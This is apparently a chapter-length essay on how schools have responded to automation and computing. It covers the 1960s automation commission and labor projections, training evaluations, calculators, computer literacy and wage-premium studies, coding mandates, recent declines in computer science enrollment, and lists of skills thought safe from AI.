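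From 1953 to 1960 the economy had grown by only 2.4 percent a year, compared with 5.2 percent in the six years before. The commission calculated that another 0.4 points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. It also found less evidence of a technological revolution than the headlines had implied. Output per hour had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, up from 2 percent in the decades before. Outside agriculture it had grown by only 2.5 percent a year, so much of the acceleration had happened on farms.

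The best evidence came while the commission was sitting. Congress cut taxes in early 1964, people and firms spent more, and unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to about 4. It fell most among the least educated, whereas the new jobs should have gone mostly to educated people if machines had left the unskilled with nothing to do. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8 to 4.1 percent among high school graduates, and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates.

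Military spending and the draft during the Vietnam War also reduced unemployment. But the unemployment rate was already down to 4.6 percent in June 1965, before most of the troop buildup. Military spending is also a form of demand, so any jobs it created for unskilled workers are evidence that employers could still use them.

The commission acknowledged that some people lost their jobs to machines. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", meaning that a miner could lose his job for good even though the country had plenty of work for others. Three union leaders, joined by Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, complained in a comment that the report lacked urgency, though they agreed with most of its recommendations.

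### What the commission wanted schools to do

The commission compared the labor market to a line of people waiting for work. Employers start at the front, with the people they find most attractive, and go only as far back as they need to. Education moves a person forward in the line. If there are 95 jobs for 100 people and the last five go back to school, they may be hired ahead of five others, who will be unemployed instead. Schooling could therefore affect who was out of work, and a better-trained workforce would produce more, but the number of jobs depended mainly on demand.

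For that reason the commission ranked education second to an adequate supply of jobs, but it still wanted to expand schooling greatly. About 77 percent of young people were finishing high school in 1964, and the commission wanted everyone to finish. It recommended two more years of free public education at community colleges or technical schools. It also recommended full-year preschool for poor children, which would have required an estimated 100,000 more classrooms. Because some 30 million American workers had no high school diploma, it called for basic education for adults and for training that people could return to throughout their lives.

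The commission advised that most pupils wait until after high school for vocational training. It said teenagers should study language, literature, mathematics, science, history and the arts, because these would be useful in most jobs and help people adapt when jobs changed. Employers could teach the rest. The commission made an exception for pupils who would do best in vocational courses, provided they also took general subjects. Congress had just begun spending more on vocational courses in high schools, and it continued to do so.

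The country followed other parts of the advice. Enrollment at two-year colleges rose from about 1.2 million in 1965 to about 4 million in 1975, although tuition was never free nationwide. The high school graduation rate stopped rising around 1970, well short of 100 percent.

### The jobs of 1975

The commission asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs, to project employment for 1975. The table compares the projected share of jobs in each group with the actual share, calculated from figures in the bureau's *Employment and Earnings* (1976).

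| Occupation group | 1964 (%) | Projected for 1975 (%) | Actual 1975 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 12.2 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| Managers, except farm | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Clerical | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| Sales | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Craft workers and foremen | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Operatives (mostly machine operators and drivers) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 15.2 |
| Laborers, except farm | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
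| Service | 13.2 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Farm | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The match is close but not exact, because the government changed its occupational categories in 1971 and stopped including 14- and 15-year-olds in the main count. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, adjusted for such changes where possible and measured growth from 1960. Professional and technical jobs grew by 73 percent, as projected. Total employment grew by 31 percent, against a projected 33 percent.

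The largest error in the table was for operatives, the category that covered factory and driving jobs. The commission expected nearly 2 million more of them in 1975 than in 1964, but there were 12.9 million in both years. A recession explains only part of this, since unemployment was 8.3 percent in December 1975 and the projection had assumed 3 percent. Carey and Kasunic's *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment* (1982) reports that the bureau later projected 15.4 million operatives for 1980. The number reached only 14.5 million in 1979, before the next recession, and was 13.8 million in 1980.

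Even so, the commission was right that less skilled work would not disappear within a decade. Operatives, laborers and service workers together held 25.8 million jobs in 1964 and about 28.6 million in 1975. The reassurance would not have held much longer. In 1981 the bureau expected these groups to account for 34 percent of job growth between 1978 and 1990, but they accounted for 9 percent. Professional, technical and managerial jobs accounted for 52 percent, nearly twice the bureau's forecast. According to The American Interest, automation began to take a heavy toll on American industry after the recession of 1973–74, by which time the public debate had ended.

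Forecasts for single occupations, which schools need when choosing trade courses, were much worse. Rosenthal reports that the 1975 projections for 76 occupations were off by an average of 21 percent. For 12 of the 76, the bureau got the direction of change wrong, and 11 of those shrank when it had expected growth. The projections for 1980 were no better. Carey and Kasunic found that the bureau projected 181,000 too many telephone operators, partly because phone companies needed fewer operators per employee than expected, and 444,000 too few cashiers. It failed to foresee the decline of 12 of the 18 occupations that shrank. In 46 of 64 cases, a straight-line extension of the past trend would have been more accurate than the bureau's projection.

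These errors support the commission's advice to keep most high school courses general. The commission could see that the country would need many more professionals and clerks and fewer farmers, which was a reason to keep teenagers in school. But neither it nor anyone else could reliably predict which trades schools should teach. Even the size of the workforce was hard to predict. *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (Fullerton, 1982) found that all four of the bureau's projections for 1980 were too low, mostly because many more women took jobs than expected.

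### Did retraining work?

Based on early comparisons of costs and benefits, the commission believed that the 1962 training program was already paying for itself. But the program was too small to have caused the fall in unemployment. Kennedy had asked for several hundred thousand training places over four years, while 14.1 million Americans were out of work at some point in 1964 alone.

The best-known early evaluation, by the economist Orley Ashenfelter, appeared in 1978. He took everyone who began classroom training under the act in the first three months of 1964, matched them to their Social Security earnings records, and compared them with a sample of other workers. The comparison was difficult because trainees' earnings had usually dropped just before they enrolled, often because they had lost a job. Many would have recovered some of their pay without training.

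A training program can look excellent or useless depending on the year from which pay gains are measured. Suppose a man earned $4,000 in 1962, lost his job and earned $3,000 in 1963, trained in 1964, and earned $4,400 in 1965, while other workers' pay rose by $200 a year. From 1963 to 1965, his pay rose by $1,400, which is $1,000 more than theirs. From 1962 to 1965, it rose by $400, which is $200 less than theirs.

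Ashenfelter estimated that training raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first, and by perhaps half that after five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, with no sign of a decline. These were useful sums when many trainees earned only a few thousand dollars a year, but the wide ranges show how much the estimates depended on the method. Ashenfelter came to believe that only random assignment, in which a lottery decides who gets a place, could settle the question.

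Researchers ran such an experiment in the late 1980s on a later program, under the Job Training Partnership Act. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed federal training programs, drew attention to the results for young people. Training had no significant effect on young women's earnings and reduced young men's by 7.9 percent. Adults, especially women, saw modest gains.

Workers who lose established jobs, the people Kennedy had in mind, have been among the hardest to help. Training under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 moderately raised pay for low-income adults in two states but did little for laid-off workers. In a separate program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, only about 38 percent of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. Those who did recovered slightly more of their old pay than the other trainees. Retraining for a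 particular occupation therefore has the same forecasting problem as a high school trade course.

### The new math

The most visible change in classrooms was the "new math". Mathematicians at the University of Illinois had begun rewriting the high school math course in 1951. After Sputnik, the federal National Science Foundation paid the School Mathematics Study Group, led by Edward Begle, to write textbooks for the whole country. The aim was to produce more scientists and engineers, and to teach children why mathematics works instead of only how to get answers. Some supporters added that computers would soon do the arithmetic.

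Older textbooks taught children to take 27 from 52 by borrowing a ten. The new books explained that 52 is also 40 plus 12, so that children could see why borrowing works. They also introduced sets in the early grades and had children write numbers in other bases, such as 52 as 64 in base eight.

The Study Group followed about 112,000 students during the 1960s to compare textbooks. Students tended to do best at whatever their books emphasized. Those with traditional books were generally better at calculation, and those with the Study Group's books at problems that required understanding. Whether it was worth giving up some skill at calculation for better understanding depended on how soon machines would take over calculation. In 1965 a cashier or a carpenter still had to do sums by hand, and pocket calculators did not become cheap until the mid-1970s.

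Parents could not follow their children's homework, and many elementary teachers had little training in the new material. The mathematician Morris Kline attacked the reform in *Why Johnny Can't Add* in 1973, and schools soon returned to drilling basic skills. It was unclear how much of the new math most children had been taught. A national committee of mathematics educators reported in 1975 that elementary classrooms had changed much less than the textbooks.

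## Calculators, computer literacy and learning to code, 1975–2026

Pocket calculators became cheap just as American schools were going back to drilling arithmetic. The first ones cost hundreds of dollars in the early 1970s, but by 1976 some sold for as little as $8 (Everill, 2025, *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*). Schools had to decide how much arithmetic to keep teaching. They faced a similar choice when personal computers arrived in the 1980s, and again when a campaign to teach programming began in 2013. In all three episodes, reformers wanted schools to teach the new machine itself, so they are the closest precedents for the AI literacy courses that schools are now adding.

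### Calculators

Teachers disagreed about calculators from the start. Science teachers in Chicago liked them because students who were weak at arithmetic could get on with the science. A teacher in Cincinnati thought calculators motivated students but wanted to keep them out of class until junior high so that children would learn to compute first. In 1976 an administrator in the Princeton school district pointed out that children already had calculators, whatever the schools decided. A year later a Texas teacher complained that students' skills might deteriorate.

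The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics sided with the reformers, arguing in its 1989 standards that businesses no longer wanted workers with "shopkeeper" arithmetic. Many parents saw homework they did not recognize and concluded that schools had stopped teaching the basics. The argument also became partisan, as Republicans tended to favor basic skills and Democrats reform.

The council was right about the labor market, since employers had less reason to value a clerk who could add long columns quickly. But children also learn arithmetic to learn other mathematics. A student factoring x² + 15x + 56 has to notice that 7 and 8 multiply to 56 and add to 15, and a calculator is little help with that. People who use calculators also need a rough idea of the answer. Someone who means to multiply 48 by 21 but types 201 will get 9,648, and will catch the mistake only by knowing that the answer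 should be about 1,000. John Egsgard, the council's president in 1977, said much the same, that people need the basics to make a calculator do what they want.

Researchers ran dozens of classroom trials, usually comparing the test results of students who used calculators in mathematics lessons with those of similar students who did not. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did as well as the others on pencil-and-paper tests, and average students often did better. Students scored much higher when they could use calculators in the test itself. The exception was fourth grade, where long use of calculators seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Children that age are usually still learning to multiply and divide large numbers by hand, so the result supports the Cincinnati teacher's caution.

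Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 later studies in 2003 and found that students' calculation and problem-solving improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no case in which calculators had held students back.

Both reviews are good evidence that calculators did little harm to children who were also learning arithmetic. They provide much less evidence about whether a school could have dropped arithmetic, because teachers kept teaching it in most of the trials.

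American schools ended up doing roughly what the trials had tested, teaching arithmetic by hand and bringing in calculators for older students. Texas Instruments won much of the market by writing lessons and training materials with teachers, who did not want a device that changed every year. Its TI-84 Plus, released in 2004, is still common in classrooms partly because it cannot reach the internet, so examiners allow it. England went further in 2014 and stopped letting 11-year-olds use calculators in national tests.

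People who want more AI in schools often cite the calculator as proof that the worriers are always wrong. Everill thinks the comparison is strained, because AI keeps changing and companies are marketing it to students as a way around their homework. In the trials, a calculator took over one step of a problem and students still had to choose the steps, so the results may not carry over to a machine that can do the whole assignment.

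### Computer literacy

In 1983 the federal report *A Nation at Risk* recommended that every high school student take half a year of computer science. By then many schools had bought their first personal computers, and "computer literacy" had become a popular name for any teaching that used them.

High schools mostly taught the computer as a subject of its own. Tyack and Hansot (1985), in *Futures That Never Happened*, reported that about two-thirds of high schools' instructional time on computers went to programming or computer literacy courses, and perhaps another tenth to courses such as word processing. They compared these courses to typing. Elementary schools spent about 40 percent of their computer time on drills, usually for struggling children, and about 20 percent on educational games.

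The education historians Tyack and Hansot expected most teachers to use computers in familiar ways, based on how schools had taken up earlier tools. In 1936, after a decade of excitement about film and radio, a survey of 21,000 school districts counted about 11,000 radios and 450 sound projectors. After a decade of enthusiasm for television, a 1961 study found fewer than two sets per district. Teachers had kept the tools that fitted how they already worked, such as the blackboard, cheap paper and the calculator.

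Some people hoped programming would teach children to think. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, helped create Logo, a language in which children steered a "turtle" around the screen. He believed that planning the turtle's moves would make them better at planning in general. Roy Pea and Midian Kurland tested the idea in 1984 with children who had spent a year programming in Logo. These children did no better on a planning task away from the computer than children who had not programmed.

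The more practical lessons went out of date quickly. Students learning word processing in the late 1980s probably memorized WordPerfect's function keys and started the program by typing commands. By the mid-1990s most offices were moving to Microsoft Word, which people ran with a mouse and menus. Touch-typing and knowing how to organize a document still helped, but the commands had lasted less than a decade.

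Courses in office software persisted anyway. In 2012 Michael Gove, England's education secretary, complained that bored teachers were teaching bored children to use Word and Excel. By then most teenagers could pick up such programs by themselves. The government scrapped these courses, and in 2014 England began teaching all children to program from the age of five.

### Computers, pencils and pay

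The strongest economic argument for teaching computer use came from the Princeton economist Alan Krueger. The share of American workers who used a computer on the job rose from about 25 percent in 1984 to 37 percent in 1989, and they earned more than workers who did not. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1991, published in a leading journal in 1993), Krueger tried to estimate how much of that gap was due to computer use.

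In 1989, people who used a computer at work earned 38 percent more an hour than people who did not. But computer users had more schooling and differed in other ways, so Krueger compared people with the same education, experience, sex, race and union membership. The gap fell to about 20 percent. It fell to about 14 percent when he also compared people within the same detailed occupation, and to about 11 percent when he compared them within the same occupation and industry. He concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10 to 15 percent.

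Krueger checked whether employers were simply giving computers to their most capable workers. If that explained the wage premium, people who used a computer only at home should also have earned a lot more. They earned 7 percent more than people who used no computer, while people who used one only at work earned about 18 percent more. He found a premium of about 9 percent even among secretaries. He also called temporary employment agencies, which said that a secretary with computer skills typically earned $12.77 an hour, compared with $9.14 for an otherwise identical secretary without them.

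He suggested that public training programs should perhaps focus on computer skills. If the 10 to 15 percent figure was right, a short course could raise pay by more than a year of school would.

In *The returns to computer use revisited* (1997), the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke ran the same kind of comparison on three large surveys of German workers, which asked about many of the tools people used on the job. German computer users had a wage premium very similar to the American one, and so did people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils.

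Practically every German adult can use a pencil, so employers had no reason to pay extra for the skill. Pencil use must have reflected something else about the worker or the job. Suppose two men have the same age and schooling. One is organized and good with customers, and he gets a desk job at $15 an hour, where he uses a computer and a pencil. The other loads trucks for $13. A survey that records the men's schooling and tools, but not how organized they are, will show that the computer user earns 15 percent more and that the pencil user does too, because the same man uses both.

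Teaching the truck loader to use a computer would raise his pay no more than teaching him to use a pencil, unless he also got the desk job. The pencil result shows that Krueger's method could have produced a premium of 10 or 15 percent even if computer skills were worthless, though it does not prove that they were.

Krueger's own paper contained hints of this. Of the tasks people did on computers at work, e-mail was associated with the highest pay. Krueger attributed this to the number of senior executives who used e-mail, which suggests that the higher pay reflected their positions rather than their use of it.

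The size of the premium was also suspicious. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a critique published by the Levy Economics Institute, pointed out that it was more than twice the estimated return to a year of education. Learning to use a word processor took a few weeks at most. If the skill paid that well, workers should have rushed to learn it, and the premium should have shrunk. Krueger found that the premium rose slightly between 1984 and 1989, and he attributed this to demand for workers with computer skills growing at least as fast as their supply.

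The temporary agencies' answers can also support the critics. About 62 percent of the agencies trained secretaries on computers before placing them, almost always at the agency's own expense, even though the secretaries were free to leave afterwards. Krueger took this as a sign that the skill was valuable. But the training was also cheap enough for agencies to give away, so schools had little reason to spend a semester on it.

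A better test follows the same people over time. The economists Horst Entorf, Michel Gollac and Francis Kramarz did this in France and found that computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than other workers, but had already been better paid before they got computers. Using a computer raised their pay by only about 2 percent.

Borghans and ter Weel (2003), in *Are Computer Skills the New Basic Skills?*, compared the value of writing, mathematics and computer skills among British workers who used computers. Being able to write documents and do mathematical analysis raised pay substantially, but being able to use a computer effectively did not.

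Spitz-Oener (2008), in *Returns to pencil use revisited*, defended part of Krueger's case against the pencil study. She found that in West Germany the spread of computers, unlike that of pencils, had shifted people's work from routine tasks toward analysis and dealing with other people. She estimated that computer users earned 8 to 15 percent more. But she attributed this to the rising value of skills that computers complemented, such as analysis and dealing with people, which a computer literacy course does not teach.

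Together, these studies suggest that computers raised the pay of some people who used them, mainly because those people could write, calculate or solve problems. A school that replaced an hour of writing with an hour of word processing commands probably left its students worse off. Many office jobs came to require computer skills, and a secretary who could not use a computer in 1995 would have struggled to find work. But employers rarely pay extra for something that nearly every applicant can do. Krueger noted that by 1989 more than half of American students were getting computer training at school, and guessed that the pay premium for computer use would fall as they entered the workforce.

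### Learning to code

The next campaign promoted programming, a scarcer skill. In 2013 the nonprofit Code.org began urging schools to teach it, and its Hour of Code introduced millions of children to programming through short online exercises. President Barack Obama joined an Hour of Code event with middle-school students the following year. Code.org mainly cited a shortage of workers. In 2022 it counted more than 450,000 open computing jobs in the United States and only 90,000 new graduates with a computer science degree.

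These numbers were less alarming than they looked. A large industry always has many vacancies, and firms fill most of them by hiring experienced people from other firms, which creates new vacancies there. Graduates in mathematics, engineering and other subjects also take programming jobs. Pay was the better argument for learning to code, since the median computing worker earned about $100,500 in 2022, compared with about $44,700 for workers in occupations outside science and technology.

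Liu, Conrad and Blazar (2024), in *High school computer science impacts college majors and increases earnings*, report that the number of states requiring every high school to offer computer science rose from 4 in 2017 to 30 in 2023. Eight of them also required students to take it to graduate. The share of public high schools offering a computer science course rose from 35 percent in 2017–18 to 53 percent in 2021–22, and EdSurge (2024) gives a later estimate of 57 percent.

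Finding teachers was harder than passing laws, because people who can program have better-paid options. In Maryland, most high schools that offered computer science had only one teacher for it, and many of these teachers had trained in another subject.

The new courses also took time from old ones. California never required computer science, but the share of its high school students whose school offered it rose from 45 percent in 2003 to 79 percent in 2019. Paul Bruno and Colleen Lewis of the University of Illinois studied the results, which CSBA's *Studies examine effects of California's push for computer science education* summarizes for the state's school boards. Enrollment in humanities courses and electives fell. Mathematics and English scores neither improved nor worsened at schools where more students took computing. This is further reason to doubt that programming teaches people to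 think, although Bruno and Lewis could see only schools' average scores, not individual students'.

The campaign also aimed to bring in students who had rarely studied computing, partly through a new Advanced Placement course, which teaches college-level material in high school. Ganelin and Dee (2025), in *New Advanced Placement course designed to broaden access promotes participation*, found that the course drew more students and a more diverse group.

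### What the courses did in Maryland

Liu, Conrad and Blazar's *Computer Science for All?* (2024) provides the best evidence on whether high school computing courses benefit students. It studies Maryland, where high schools started offering rigorous computer science courses in different years, most of them before a 2018 law required it. The share of schools offering one rose from about 60 percent in 2013 to more than 90 percent by 2020. The courses ranged from a general introduction to Advanced Placement classes and cybersecurity.

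Liu and colleagues compared students who were enrolled when their school first offered a computing course with students who had left before it began. They then subtracted the difference between the same entering classes at schools that did not yet offer a course. If a school first offered one in 2014–15, for example, the first group had entered between 2011 and 2014 and the second in 2010 or earlier. They left out students who entered after the course began, because some might have chosen the school for it. They also left out every school that already taught any computing in 2013, since they could not tell when it had started. That left 50,507 students in 58 schools, who were poorer than the state average and had lower test scores.

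Offering a computer science course persuaded about 6 percent of students to take one. Taking it made these students 10.2 percentage points more likely to start college as computer science majors and 5.5 points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree in the subject. The researchers calculated these effects by dividing the change among all students by the share persuaded to take the course. In a school with 1,000 students, about 62 more would take the course, about 6 more would start a computer science major, and about 3 more would earn the degree. The course did not clearly change how many students finished high school, went to college or graduated from college, so most of the new computer science graduates would otherwise have earned a degree in another subject.

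The results for work and pay cover everyone whose school offered a course, whether or not they took it. At age 24 they were 2.6 percentage points more likely to have a job, and those with jobs earned about 8 percent more. Women, Black students and students from low-income families gained 10 to 14 percent. In a 2026 summary of the study for policymakers, Liu and colleagues call the state's policy "a promising approach" and suggest that other states consider making the subject compulsory.

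The 8 percent figure is hard to believe because so few students took the course. If 1,000 young people earn an average of $25,000 a year, an 8 percent rise adds $2 million to their total pay. If all of it went to the 62 students who took the course because it was offered, each would earn about $32,000 more a year, more than doubling their pay. Perhaps some classmates also gained, or the schools that added computer science were improving in other ways at the same time.

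The data have other weaknesses. Few students had turned 24 when the records ended, and the pay result appears to come from just two entering classes, those of 2011 and 2012. The records also leave out people who worked for the federal government, worked for themselves or left Maryland. Liu and colleagues found the estimates for students who actually took a course too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The effect on what students studied is more convincing, since it is consistent with the small number of students who took the course and changed little across different samples.

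Even the well-supported results do not justify making everyone take computing. The Maryland students who took a course because their school had begun to offer one still chose it, and they tended to be good at mathematics. The rise in enrollment was almost three times as large among the top quarter of students in mathematics as among the bottom quarter. In their transcript study, Kreisman and Stange found no gain in pay for students who took extra vocational courses only to meet a requirement, and the same might happen with computing. Liu and colleagues are more hopeful because stricter mathematics requirements had raised Black students' earnings, but general mathematics is useful in far more jobs than programming is.

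### Fewer computer science students

The students in the Maryland pay data turned 24 around 2021, when software companies were hiring heavily. That was before ChatGPT was released, and well before AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI labs, as it does now. A student who took the same course in 2026 would enter a different job market.

College students are already turning away from computer science. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrollment in computer and information science fell in a year by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programs. Total enrollment rose by 0.2 percent, and enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 percent. This was the second autumn of decline for computer science, after the Clearinghouse found drops of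 between 3.6 and 14 percent in every type of program in fall 2025. Before that, according to Fortune (2026), the subject had been one of the safest bets in higher education for more than a decade.

Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14 percent (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*). MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a boom turning to bust across the country. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduate enrollment in computer science more than doubled from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later. At Carleton College in Minnesota, MarketWatch counted 73 computer science majors among the seniors and 34 among the juniors.

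Falling enrollment shows what students expect of the job market, and they have misjudged it before. They tend to react to current news about jobs, but they graduate about four years later. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities roughly halved by 2007, according to the Computing Research Association's annual survey. Software companies were soon hiring heavily again, and people who had stayed with the subject did well.

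Figures on jobs for graduates are older and less clear. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1 percent in 2023, higher than for many other majors, including some in the humanities. But only about one in six of those employed had jobs that did not usually require a degree, compared with about 40 percent of recent graduates overall. Technology companies had cut jobs in 2022 and 2023 after hiring too many people during the pandemic, so AI was probably not the main cause of this unemployment. Payroll evidence since then shows weaker employment for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists still disagree about why.

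If the weak market is another slump, students who start the subject now may do well, as students who started after 2007 did. But AI can now do much of the work beginners used to do, such as writing a short program to someone else's specification. Graduates who can decide what to build and find the faults in what AI writes may still be in demand, but there could be far fewer jobs for them. The enrollment figures are not enough to tell whether this is a temporary slump or a lasting loss of jobs.

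For high schools, the change weakens the argument that persuaded 30 states to act. The Maryland gains depended on employers paying well for computer science graduates, and a course that moves students into the major is worth less to them if the major pays less. About 85 percent of the Maryland students who took computer science took only one course, which is not enough to train a programmer. For most students, the best case for a single course is Lewis's argument that they deserve to understand the computers around them. Schools have to weigh that against what the course replaces, which in California was often a humanities class.

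## Lists of skills thought safe from machines, 2003–2026

Word processing and coding courses taught students to use a particular machine. Some reformers have instead tried to predict what machines cannot do and teach that. Since 2003, economists, campaigners and forecasters have drawn up several lists of these skills. The lists overlap a good deal, and AI can now do much of what is on them.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

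The reasoning behind most of the lists comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). The three economists compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following holes punched in cards. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. They classed monitoring the temperature of a steel line and much bookkeeping as routine, but not driving through city traffic, which depends on tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of knowledge in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

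On this view, the amount of schooling a job takes does not determine whether a computer can do it. A bookkeeper usually has more education than a janitor, but a programmer could write down the rules a bookkeeper follows, while nobody could write down how a janitor makes sense of an unfamiliar room.

The economists built a model in which firms need both routine and non-routine work, and computers can replace people only in routine work. If the two count equally, output is the square root of (L + C) × N, where L is the routine work that people do, C is the routine work that computers do, and N is non-routine work. No firm will pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs to do it, so routine pay falls with the price of computing. If that price halves, routine pay halves too. Firms then use four times as much routine work for each unit of non-routine work, which doubles what a non-routine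 worker produces and earns.

To test this, Autor and colleagues combined a government handbook describing the tasks in each American occupation with data on who held which jobs from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to shrink in the 1970s, while work that involved analysis or dealing with people grew. The change was concentrated in the industries that computerized fastest and was small in the 1960s, before computers were common. It also appeared among workers with the same education, so the growing number of graduates cannot fully explain it. By their estimate, the model accounted for 60 percent of the shift in employers' demand toward college workers between 1970 and 1998.

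This explains well what computers did in those years, but it is a guide to what schools should teach only as long as machines need explicit rules. Autor and colleagues were careful to write that creativity and complex communication did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and they noted in a footnote that neural networks, a form of machine learning, had so far played little part.

### Expert thinking and complex communication

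Two of the three, Levy and Murnane, turned the theory into advice for schools in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They argued that the future would favor people who were good at "expert thinking" and "complex communication". Expert thinking meant solving problems that have no rule-based solution, such as a car that runs badly although the diagnostic computer finds nothing wrong. Complex communication meant getting information from people, explaining it to them or persuading them to act on it.

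Levy and Murnane did not want these skills to become new subjects. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), they explained that students still needed algebra, but a computer could solve an equation once somebody had set it up. The valuable part was recognizing which equation fitted the problem. Ordinary homework leaves that part out, because a student doing the exercises in a long division chapter already knows to divide.

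Levy and Murnane give an example from history in which two students answer a question about the Spanish Armada. One gives the date as 1588, having memorized it for an exam, but does not know why the battle mattered. The other guesses about 1590, reasoning that the English began to settle Virginia just after 1600 and would not have dared to while Spain controlled the seas. Levy and Murnane wanted more teaching that produced the second kind of answer, including more essays and presentations. They complained that cheap multiple-choice tests pushed teachers toward the first kind.

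They also insisted that reading, writing and mathematics come first. In 1989 they had visited a plant that made electronic controls for missiles, where many workers could not read and had learned their jobs by watching the people next to them. When engineers changed the components, those workers were lost because they could not read the change orders.

Their argument was weakest on what a machine could learn. They knew that software could find patterns in past cases, as mortgage lenders already used a program that predicted defaults from 14 items on an application. But they thought that writing a legal brief or turning a truck left across traffic was too complex for this approach. AI companies later used the same approach to train far larger networks on enormous amounts of text, and the resulting systems can write a brief.

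### 21st-century skills

The best-known list for schools came from the Partnership for 21st Century Skills, a coalition of technology companies and education groups formed in 2002. Teachers usually knew it as the "4 C's". Creative Educator's *The 21st-Century Classroom* lists these as communication, critical thinking, creativity and collaboration, and argues that they require a different way of teaching but no new content. Creative Educator's publisher sells classroom software.

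In practice, academic content often suffered. The teacher and writer Diana Senechal collected some of the Partnership's suggested projects, such as making an audio commercial for a favorite short story and writing a business plan for selling snacks. She objected that the Partnership praised academic subjects while making light of them, and that its ideas repeated a century of progressive education. A 2011 essay in Education Week also described how closely the new skills resembled lists from the early 1900s.

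The idea has lasted anyway. According to Tes, a British magazine for teachers, schools commonly advertise 21st-century skills, especially international schools. In April 2026, the education journalist Holly Korbey asked in *"21st Century Skills" and the Math Wars are so back* why the education industry was still spending millions on them. In November 2026, Factor recommended communication, collaboration, leadership, empathy and judgment in *For a well-prepared workforce, schools must rethink the kinds of skills*, on the grounds that AI cannot replace them.

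This is nearly the list that reformers were recommending in 2004, when computers could barely follow a spoken sentence. If people based such lists on what machines can do, the lists should have changed a great deal since. The education commentator Donald Clark (2023), in *21st Century Skills*, calls them the last refuge of "human exceptionalism" and accuses the professional classes of assuming that machines would take only other people's jobs.

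### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne asked what engineers still found hard to automate, since machine learning was already spreading beyond routine work. They identified three "bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (seeing and handling objects in cluttered places), creativity, and social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne first judged by hand whether computers could do 70 occupations, with help from machine learning specialists. They then fitted a statistical model relating those judgments to official ratings of what each job required, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score 702 occupations on how likely they were to be automatable. In Osborne's slides, a dishwasher needs little social intelligence and is easy to automate, while a public relations specialist needs a lot and is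 safe. The slides make the same contrast between a court clerk and a fashion designer for creativity, and between a telemarketer and a surgeon for handling objects.

Frey and Osborne concluded that about 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation. They estimated what machines might become able to do. The estimate did not account for whether employers would find automation worthwhile or how many new jobs would appear, but news reports often treated it as a forecast of unemployment.

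The advice in Frey (2013) depended on the order in which machines would gain human abilities. According to the passages quoted in Dawson's *As more jobs are automated*, progress in perception and manipulation would determine whether medium-risk jobs were automated. Jobs that needed creative and social intelligence would be automated only in a second wave, after a slowdown. Frey (2013) therefore recommended that low-skill workers train in tasks requiring creative and social intelligence, or subtle perception. The Conversation's *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013) gave similar advice and added that it would be "quite a while" before machines outpaced people in creative and social skills. ChatGPT appeared nine years later, and machines could write poetry and comfort lonely people well before any could clean a house.

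### The rising pay for social skills

The best evidence for any item on these lists concerns social skills. Deming, in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), found that the share of American jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points between 1980 and 2012. The share requiring a lot of mathematics but little social interaction, including many jobs in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Pay also grew faster in the social jobs, and growth was especially strong in jobs that required both mathematics and social skills.

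Deming's explanation is that social skills make it easier to divide up work. Suppose Ana can write the text of a report in two hours and prepare its charts in four, while Ben needs four hours for the text and two for the charts. Each has a report to finish, which would take six hours alone. If Ana writes the text of both reports and Ben prepares all the charts, each works for four hours, plus the time they spend explaining things to each other. If explaining takes an hour each, they both save an hour. If they misunderstand each other and it takes three, they would have been faster alone.

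He also compared Americans who started work in the mid-1980s with those who started in the mid-2000s, both at ages 25 to 33. Social skills predicted wages and full-time employment much more strongly in the later group. Kim and Kwon reanalyzed the same surveys in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (2024) and found that most of the increase was among college-educated workers.

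Social skills were worth more to a lawyer or a nurse than to someone who left school at 18, which weakens the case that they protect less educated workers from automation. The surveys also measured social skill largely by how outgoing young people said they were. Outgoing people later earned more, but the surveys cannot show that teaching teamwork in school would raise students' pay.

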